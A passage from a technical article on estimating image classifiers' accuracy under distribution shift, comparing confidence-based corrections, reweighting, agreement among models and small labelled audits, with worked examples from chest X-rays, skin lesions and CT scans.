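Li and colleagues built these versions into an open-source tool called MOVAL and tested it on ResNets for three tasks, with 197 shifts in total. Two tasks used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For these, they trained on a subset in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, and tested on artificially damaged images. The third task was to classify skin lesions into seven types, with training images from one collection and test images from seven others. The errors below are in percentage points, averaged over the three tasks.

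| Correction | One number for all classes | One number per class |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| Threshold | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| Temperature, then threshold | 4.45 | 2.93 |

Class-specific numbers reduced every method's error, but the choice of method mattered more. Even with class-specific numbers, the difference of confidences had more than twice the error of the ordinary threshold. MOVAL can also average several corrected scores, which gave an error of 3.09 points. Li and colleagues chose a different combination for each task and metric, so an operator with a new task would first have to find a suitable combination.

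Class-specific corrections can still fail badly when the class mix changes greatly. When the CIFAR-10 test set contained only the two rarest classes, these corrections left an average error of 21.7 points, down from 27.0. They also need labelled source examples of every class. If a class has too few, MOVAL can group it with classes that the model predicts about as often and fit one number for the group.

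Li and colleagues designed the tool for changes of scanner, protocol or site, and recommend it only where the labelling rules and the patient population stay the same. They say they only assume that the fitted numbers also hold for target data. They have not yet tested the tool broadly on modern foundation models, so their results do not show how well it would correct the underconfident networks described earlier.

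### A test on chest X-rays

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested similar corrections on three public collections, each containing between 112,120 and 223,228 chest X-rays. For each collection, they trained separate ResNet-50s to detect fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. They estimated each of the nine classifiers' performance on held-out X-rays from the same collection and on the other two collections. The class-specific versions treat "disease" and "no disease" predictions separately. The table gives errors in percentage points. Precision is the share of "disease" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of diseased patients that the classifier labels "disease".

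| Method | Accuracy, same collection | Accuracy, other collections | Precision, other collections | Recall, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 6.4 | 47.6 | 12.4 |
| Threshold | 0.3 | 6.4 | 23.6 | 16.0 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 6.8 | 19.2 | 14.6 |
| Class-specific threshold | 0.4 | 2.8 | 14.8 | 10.5 |
| Class-specific difference | 0.4 | 3.6 | 15.5 | 18.8 |

On new X-rays from the same collection, all four corrections almost eliminated the error in estimated accuracy. On X-rays from other collections, the ordinary threshold and difference methods did no better than uncorrected average confidence, while the class-specific versions roughly halved the error. None of the methods estimated precision well, although precision matters more than accuracy for many diseases. Temperature scaling brought no consistent improvement, so Flühmann and colleagues left it out of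 the main comparison.

They also created two artificial shifts to see what causes failures. In one, they drew white bars on the X-rays so that the bars matched the diagnosis in 80% of the training images, appearing on diseased patients and not on others. They then varied this share from 0% to 100% in the test images. All the methods detected the fall in accuracy when the bars became misleading, but underestimated its size. The threshold methods came closest, as the proof by Garg and colleagues would suggest.

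For the other shift, they varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%. The threshold and difference estimates were accurate near the original 38% and became less accurate as the share moved away from it. Class-specific corrections cannot prevent this, because they can adjust for how often the classifier predicts each class but not for a change in how often those predictions are right. In the pneumonia example above, the label shift reduces the share of "pneumonia" predictions that are right from 75% to 25%, because 270 of the 360 films with a shadow now come from healthy patients. The scores on those films do not change, so a correction fitted to "pneumonia" predictions on source data still gives 75%.

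### Why studies disagree about the best method

The threshold method was clearly the best in the tests by Garg and colleagues. However, it did no better than average confidence on X-rays from other collections, and it underestimated accuracy in the simulation by Kivimäki and colleagues. These results are compatible because the methods suit different kinds of behaviour under shift.

If a calibrated classifier's confidence on source data is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, its accuracy is 80%, and 80% of the images score above 0.68. The threshold method then estimates target accuracy as the share of target images that score above 0.68. If confidence on harder target images is spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, the threshold estimate is 60% and average confidence is 70%. Average confidence is correct if the classifier is still calibrated, but the threshold estimate is correct if the classifier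 has become overconfident and its true accuracy is 60%.

Kivimäki and colleagues simulated classifiers that stayed calibrated, which favours average confidence. Garg and colleagues tested real networks that mostly became overconfident under shift, which favours a method that gives lower estimates. A network that is still underconfident after the shift might not suit either method.

How good a correction looks also depends on the baseline. On natural ImageNet shifts, the threshold method's error was about an eighth that of raw average confidence, but more than a third that of temperature-scaled average confidence. Studies that compare a new method only with raw confidence therefore exaggerate its advantage over temperature scaling, which operators can easily apply.

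The test data also differ. All but seven of the 197 shifts in the MOVAL tests were artificial damage to small photographs, which changes the images but not the class frequencies. The X-ray collections came from different groups of patients, so the share with each disease probably changed too. On the X-rays, correcting confidence separately for each predicted class mattered more than whether the correction used a threshold or a difference.

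### Reweighting source data to resemble target data

Under a pure covariate shift, a correction can give more weight to the source images that most resemble the target images. Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, use this idea in a method called PAPE. An operator first trains a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it gives a source input x a probability h(x) of coming from the target data, the weight of that input is

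$$w(x) = \frac{n_s}{n_t} \cdot \frac{h(x)}{1 - h(x)}$$

where n_s and n_t are the numbers of source and target inputs. The operator then fits a recalibrator on the labelled source data, counting each case according to its weight, applies it to the target scores and averages the results.

This would solve the problem of the wildlife classifier described earlier. At a confidence of 0.8, it was right on 90% of daytime photographs and 70% of night ones, and the share of night photographs rose from 50% to 90% when it moved to a new site. With equal numbers of source and target images, the second classifier should give a night photograph a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 of coming from the new site, which makes its weight 1.8. Daytime photographs get a weight of 0.2. The weighted share correct is

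$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1.8 \times 0.7 = 0.72$$

The recalibrator therefore changes 0.8 to 0.72, the true accuracy at the new site.

Białek and colleagues, most of whom worked at NannyML, tested PAPE on tabular data from the US census. They used 959 combinations of dataset and model, and estimated accuracy for batches of 2,000 people. Errors are in units of the standard error of each model's accuracy, so chance alone would produce an average error of about 0.8. PAPE had the lowest average error, 0.97, but recalibrated average confidence was only slightly worse at 1.08. The difference of confidences averaged 1.13. The threshold method averaged 1.58, hardly better than the 1.62 from assuming that accuracy had not changed from the source data.

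These results don include a comparable test on images, which are harder for this method. The formula requires source examples of every kind of input in the target data. If a new camera gives every photograph a slight tint, the second classifier can separate old from new almost perfectly. Nearly all source images then get a weight close to zero, and the few that look like new ones dominate the result. With equal numbers of source and target images, a source image with h(x) = 0.99 gets a weight of 99, while one with h(x) = 0.01 gets a weight of about 0.01.

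Calibration does not require matching the whole distribution of images. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) proved in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that, under covariate shift, confidence scores calibrated on source data stay calibrated if and only if source and target images with the same score have the same average chance of being classified correctly. The wildlife classifier does not meet this condition, because the chance at a score of 0.8 drops from 80% to 72%. If the chance had stayed at 80%, scores of 0.8 would have remained calibrated, however different the day and night photographs looked.

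Dong and colleagues turn the condition into an additional training objective that reduces the difference between the two averages. Because there are no target labels, the method uses an extra output layer, trained on source data, to estimate the chance that each image is classified correctly. The method avoids extreme weights, but it still depends on those estimates being accurate for the target images.

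### Adding the spread of predictions over classes

Measures that combine confidence with the spread of predictions over classes, like the one by Tu and colleagues described earlier, can reveal when a classifier is confidently assigning nearly every image to one class. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 measures of confidence, spread or both, and found that the nuclear norm worked best overall. To compute it, they put the K class probabilities of n images into a table P with one row per image, add up its singular values (which measure how much the rows vary in independent directions) and divide by the largest possible total:

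$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n, K)\cdot n}}$$

With four images and two classes, the result is 1 if the classifier is certain about every image and assigns two to each class. The result is 0.71 if it is certain that all four belong to the same class, although average confidence is 1 in both cases. If it gives both classes a probability of 0.5 on every image, the result is 0.5.

Deng and colleagues ran each classifier on many damaged versions of its test images and measured how well a straight line fit the relationship between each measure and accuracy, using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no relationship. Over all their classifiers, the mean R² was 0.863 for average confidence, 0.891 for the threshold method and 0.984 for the nuclear norm. The nuclear norm's advantage was especially large for a ConvNeXt on damaged ImageNet photographs, where its R² was 0.967, compared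 with 0.543 for average confidence and 0.409 for the threshold method. This is one of the few results for a newer network, and it suggests that tracking such a network's accuracy takes more than a better threshold.

Even with a high R², the nuclear norm is not itself an estimate of accuracy. To convert it into a percentage, an operator has to fit a line on labelled images with artificial damage. A constant error also doesn't affect R². For the same ConvNeXt, subtracting the source gap moved every estimate by the same amount, so R² stayed at 0.543.

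These measures work best when the true classes are about equally common. At a camera-trap site where 95% of the animals are foxes, a good classifier should label most images as foxes. When Deng and colleagues made the ImageNet test sets strongly unbalanced, the combined measures became less reliable, while average confidence kept a consistent relationship with accuracy. Deng and colleagues also ranked 66 networks on camera-trap images by how evenly their predictions were spread across classes. The rank correlation with true performance was −0.415, so networks with more even predictions tended to perform worse. The correlation for average confidence was 0.912.

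### Agreement among several models

An operator can estimate accuracy from the agreement between two networks instead of from one network's confidence. Both networks are trained on the same data from different random starting points, and the estimate is the share of target images on which they agree. Garg and colleagues include this method in their table of results as the disagreement method. It doubles the computation needed for training, and the estimate matches the first network's accuracy only if the two networks give the same wrong answer as often as the first is right and the second is wrong.

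Suppose two networks are each right on 80% of the images, and the share of images on which they agree is used to estimate their accuracy. They agree when both are right and when both give the same wrong answer. If both are right on 72% of the images and share a wrong answer on 8%, they agree on 80%, and the estimate is correct. If both are right on 64% and they never give the same wrong answer, the estimate is 16 points too low. If they make all the same mistakes, they agree on every image and the estimate is 100%.

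Agreement has the practical advantage of requiring only a model's predictions. Fang and colleagues used it to check a commercial product that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans but does not provide the outputs behind its answers. They trained five networks of different designs on the same task and counted how many agreed with the product on each of 2,919 scans.

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share right |
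|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 91.5% |
| At least one network disagrees | 848 | 454 | 65.1% |
| All scans | 2,327 | 592 | 79.7% |

The researchers designed this monitor to show radiologists which individual results to check. The share of scans with full agreement was 55%, far below the product's accuracy, so it cannot serve as an accuracy estimate by itself. A hospital could estimate accuracy from it by assuming that the product remains right on 91.5% of the scans with full agreement and 65.1% of the others. If the share fell to 45%, the estimate would be 0.45 × 91.5% + 0.55 × 65.1% = 77.0%. Fang and colleagues suggest watching agreement over time for signs of change, but they did not test this use.

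The monitor needs no labels once it is running, but its five networks were trained on 18,370 labelled scans. Error detection improved little beyond about 10,000 training scans, and four or five networks were enough. The 138 errors that all five networks shared with the product mostly involved extremely faint bleeding, or features such as calcium deposits that look like blood. If such scans became more common, accuracy could fall while agreement stayed high.

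## How can a small labelled sample check average confidence?

An operator can choose a few hundred target images at random, have people label them, and compare the classifier's accuracy on them with its average confidence. The proof that no correction always works covers only operators with no target labels, so it does not apply to this check. If accuracy is 80%, about 250 labels give a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points.

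### The size of a simple audit

Suppose the classifier is right on a share a of n randomly chosen images. The 95% range for its accuracy on all the target images is approximately

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With a = 0.80, a margin of 0.05 requires n = 1.96² × 0.16/0.05² = 246 labels. The table gives n for other accuracies and margins.

| Accuracy | ±5 points | ±2 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
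| 80% | 246 | 1,537 | 6,147 |
| 90% | 139 | 865 | 3,458 |
| 95% | 73 | 457 | 1,825 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The size of the collection hardly matters, so 250 random labels give about the same margin for ten million images as for ten thousand. The 73 in the bottom row is rough, because a sample that small would contain only about four errors.

With 250 labels, chance alone could explain the gap between an accuracy of 80% and an average confidence of 83%, but almost certainly not a gap of 10 points. This assumes that every target image had the same chance of selection, which is not true of the first 250 images of the month or of 250 images from the most convenient site. Bursts of near-identical photographs also widen the range of gaps that chance could explain, so it is better to label one image from each of many bursts than every image from a few.

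### Adding the confidence scores

The simple audit ignores the scores on the unlabelled images. If the sampled images have lower confidence than the whole collection, they are probably harder than average, and accuracy on them is probably a little too low. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for using such information, and note that for averages it is the "difference estimator" of survey statistics. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, apply it to a classifier's accuracy. The estimate is the average confidence over all N images plus the mean of "correct minus confidence" over the n labelled ones:

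$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (C_i - S_i)$$

Suppose a classifier's average confidence on 100,000 images is 0.91. On a random labelled sample of 400 of them, its accuracy is 0.80 and its average confidence is 0.90. The correction is 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10, so the estimated accuracy for the full set is 0.91 − 0.10 = 0.81, one percentage point above the sample's accuracy.

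This method is the difference of confidences with labels from the target data instead of the source data, so it does not assume that the signed gap between average confidence and accuracy is the same in both. The gap in a random sample of target images equals, on average, the gap across all the target data, so the accuracy estimate is unbiased even if the scores are badly calibrated.

The 95% margin is

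$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(C-S)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(S)}{N}}$$

With 100,000 images, the second term is negligible. If C − S has a standard deviation of 0.38 in the sample, the margin of error is 3.7 points, compared with 3.9 from the labels alone. This puts accuracy between 77.3% and 84.7% and the signed gap between +6.3 and +13.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the overconfidence.

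Boyeau and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the labelled images are not representative of the data in use. If a new camera arrived in February, for example, the guarantee from an audit of January's images may not hold for March's.

### How many labels the scores save

In the example above, the scores barely narrowed the range. For calibrated scores, the saving depends on how much they vary. At each confidence S, C − S then has a mean of zero and a variance of S(1 − S). Averaged over all images, and using the fact that E[S] equals the accuracy a,

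$$E[S(1-S)] = a - E[S^2] = a(1-a) - \text{Var}(S)$$

With labels alone, the variance per image is a(1 − a). The number of labels needed for a given margin is proportional to the variance, so

$$\text{share of labels saved} = \frac{\text{Var}(S)}{a(1-a)}$$

If perfectly calibrated confidence scores are 1.0 for half the images and 0.6 for the other half, accuracy is 0.80 and the variance of the scores is 0.04. Using the scores reduces the number of labels needed by 0.04/0.16, or 25%, so 185 labels give as precise an estimate as 246 would without them. If every image has confidence 0.80, the variance is zero and the scores don't reduce the number of labels needed, even though they are still perfectly calibrated. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, for scores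 that give the true chance of a correct prediction on each image.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for scores that may not be calibrated. The share of labels saved is about R², the squared correlation between the scores and the outcomes, provided there are many more unlabelled images than labelled ones. In the paper's simulations, the benefit of more unlabelled data levelled off at 10 to 20 times the number of labels.

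Using a classifier's predictions can reduce the number of labels needed very little when the outcome is rare. Chen and colleagues planned a study to estimate the share of skin photographs that show melanoma, which was 1.8%. Their best classifier separated melanomas from other lesions with an AUROC of 0.83, but using its predictions only reduced the number of labels needed from 1,334 to 1,296. Errors are also rare in an accurate classifier. If half its images have confidence 1.0 and half 0.96, and each figure matches the accuracy for that half, the scores rank correct predictions above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76 but reduce the number of labels needed by only 2%.

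Label savings were larger for five ResNets on ImageNet, where errors are common. Boyeau and colleagues hid most of the validation labels, estimated each network's accuracy from the rest, and repeated this for 250 random splits. Adding the confidence scores improved precision about as much as having 50% more labels would have.

Poor scores can make the estimate worse than one based on the labels alone. The earlier classifier is right on 75% of images at confidence scores of both 0.95 and 0.55, so its scores are uninformative. Subtracting them only adds noise, so the method needs 21% more labels than a simple audit for the same precision. A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the scores by a weight that it estimates from the labelled sample. With enough labels, the weight for this classifier would be close to zero.

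Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that estimating the weight has a cost of its own. For bell-shaped data, the tuned version beats labels alone only if the correlation between scores and outcomes exceeds

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.05 with 400. Outcomes that are either right or wrong are not bell-shaped, so these thresholds are only a rough guide. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, only 87% of the tuned method's ranges contained the true value, fewer than with labels alone. With several hundred labels, the cost of tuning is minor.

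### Sampling by confidence band

Confidence can also help decide which images people label. In stratified labelling, the operator sorts the target images into bands by confidence and labels a random sample from each band. The accuracy estimate is the average of the bands' accuracies, weighted by each band's share of the target images. If each band gets labels in proportion to its size, this saves about as many labels as using the scores only after labelling, which is again 25% in the example with scores of 1.0 and 0.6.

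Fogliato and colleagues tested this with a CLIP model on many image collections, using ten bands. Stratified labelling needed about a tenth as many labels as plain random labelling for the same precision on CIFAR-10, but saved none on Dmlab Frames. They recommend stratified labelling as the default. Adding uncalibrated scores to a plain random sample was riskier and, on some collections, did substantially worse than using the labels alone. Calibrating the scores solved this, but the calibration used labels for half of each collection, which no operator planning a small audit would have.

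In theory, the operator can save more by labelling fewer images in bands where nearly every prediction should be right. In the example, labelling only the images at 0.6 would raise the saving from 25% to 62.5%. But if the classifier is actually right on only 94% of the images at 1.0, true accuracy is 77%, and an audit that labelled none of those images would still report 80%. Fogliato and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs, where the supposedly optimal plan assigned too few labels to the band near 1.

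*Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* relies less on the scores, because its algorithm selects the next band to sample using the labels collected so far. In the paper's 2019 test with a DenseNet on ImageNet, the method was much more precise than uniform sampling when there were few labels, but the advantage shrank with more labels.

### Labels from uncertain images only

Many operators already have some labels because people review the images on which the classifier is least confident, but those labels are not a random sample. If a classifier is right on 95% of 800 high-confidence images and 50% of 200 low-confidence ones, its accuracy is 86%, but reviewers who see only the low-confidence images would measure 50%. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, warn that choosing the least certain images tends to overstate a model's errors.

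An operator can favour uncertain images without this bias if every image has some chance of selection and the operator knows what that chance is. Suppose people label 40 of the 800 high-confidence images and find 38 right, and label 100 of the 200 low-confidence images and find 50 right. The raw accuracy is 88/140, or 63%. But each high-confidence label represents 20 images and each low-confidence label represents two, so the weighted accuracy is

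$$\frac{38 \times 20 + 50 \times 2}{1000} = 0.86$$

Kossen and colleagues use a more elaborate version, in which an image's chance of selection depends on how likely its prediction is to be wrong. They generally advise against using the classifier under test to estimate that likelihood, because its estimate will be too low wherever it is confidently wrong. A separately trained model is more likely to select those errors for labelling.

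### Rare classes and confident errors

A sample large enough to estimate overall accuracy can be far too small to estimate accuracy on a single class. If 1.8% of skin photographs show melanoma, a random sample of 400 will include about seven melanomas. If the classifier recognises five of the seven, the 95% range for the share it recognises runs from 29% to 96%. Getting 246 melanomas by random sampling would require labelling nearly 14,000 photographs.

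Sampling extra images that the classifier calls "melanoma" takes less labelling and shows how many of those predictions are right, but the melanomas it missed are among the images it called benign. Estimating how many it missed requires labelling some of those images too, or using an outside source such as later biopsy results.

Confident errors also need their own sample. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a simple rule for complications they have never seen: after n cases without one, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. The rule comes from asking which error rate p would leave a clean sample only 5% of the time:

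$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If people check 300 images with confidence above 0.99 and find no errors, the error rate among such images could still be as high as 1%. If the collection has 90,000 of these images, a 1% rate would mean 900 confident errors. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require checking 3,000 images and finding no errors.

A sample can also miss an entire kind of error. If one faulty scanner supplies 0.5% of the images, a random sample of 400 has a 13% chance of including none of them. An operator who suspects a particular source, such as a new scanner or an unfamiliar species, should sample it separately.

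### What to report

A useful audit report gives the signed gap with its range, accuracy by confidence band and by class, and how well the scores rank predictions. It should also state how many images people labelled and how those images were chosen. The table shows how the 400 labels in the earlier example might divide into bands.

| Confidence band | Labelled images | Average confidence | Accuracy, with 95% margin |
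|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 200 | 0.98 | 93% ± 4 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 120 | 0.90 | 75% ± 8 |
| Below 0.85 | 80 | 0.70 | 55% ± 11 |
| All | 400 | 0.90 | 80% ± 4 |

Average confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 points overall, but by 5 points in the top band and 15 in the other two, so subtracting 0.10 from every score would be wrong in all three. The AUROC is about 0.74, so the scores are still somewhat useful for choosing images to review. The top band has 14 errors, compared with the four expected from its confidence. Someone should look at those 14 images, because unknown objects, misleading cues and wrong reference labels need different fixes.

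A clinical study shows that an overall figure can leave out a lot, and that a breakdown by class can also mislead. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. The main model, MedFuse, uses measurements from the patient's records as well as a chest X-ray, so it is not purely an image classifier. Its average ECE was only 2.08%. Split by true diagnosis, the error was 8.86% for patients without the condition and 49.20% for patients with it.

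A calibrated model can produce a figure like the 49.20% that the researchers interpret as severe overconfidence. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the model gives every patient a risk of 10%. Its ECE is zero, but among the patients who have the condition, the predicted risk is 10% and the true rate is 100%, a difference of 90 points. The large error for ill patients therefore shows that the model often gave them a low risk, which matters clinically, but not that the probabilities were wrong.

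The referral test is stronger evidence that the low ECE hid a problem. Referring the most uncertain patients to a doctor should improve the predictions for the remaining patients, but the AUROC for separating patients with a condition from those without it fell from 0.739 for all patients to an average of 0.705 across the referral cut-offs. Part of the fall came from extreme cut-offs, which left very few patients of one class.

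Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average after referral to 0.764, but it also raised ECE to 4.88%. Temperature scaling lowered ECE slightly, to 1.97%, and left the average at 0.705. Choosing between these versions by ECE would have selected the temperature-scaled one, which was worse for referral, although the gains from reweighting were rarely statistically significant for individual conditions.

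An image audit should check calibration by predicted class to avoid the problem with true-diagnosis groups. For example, among the images the classifier labels as melanoma, the audit should compare average confidence with the share that are melanomas. It should separately report the share of actual melanomas that the classifier finds.
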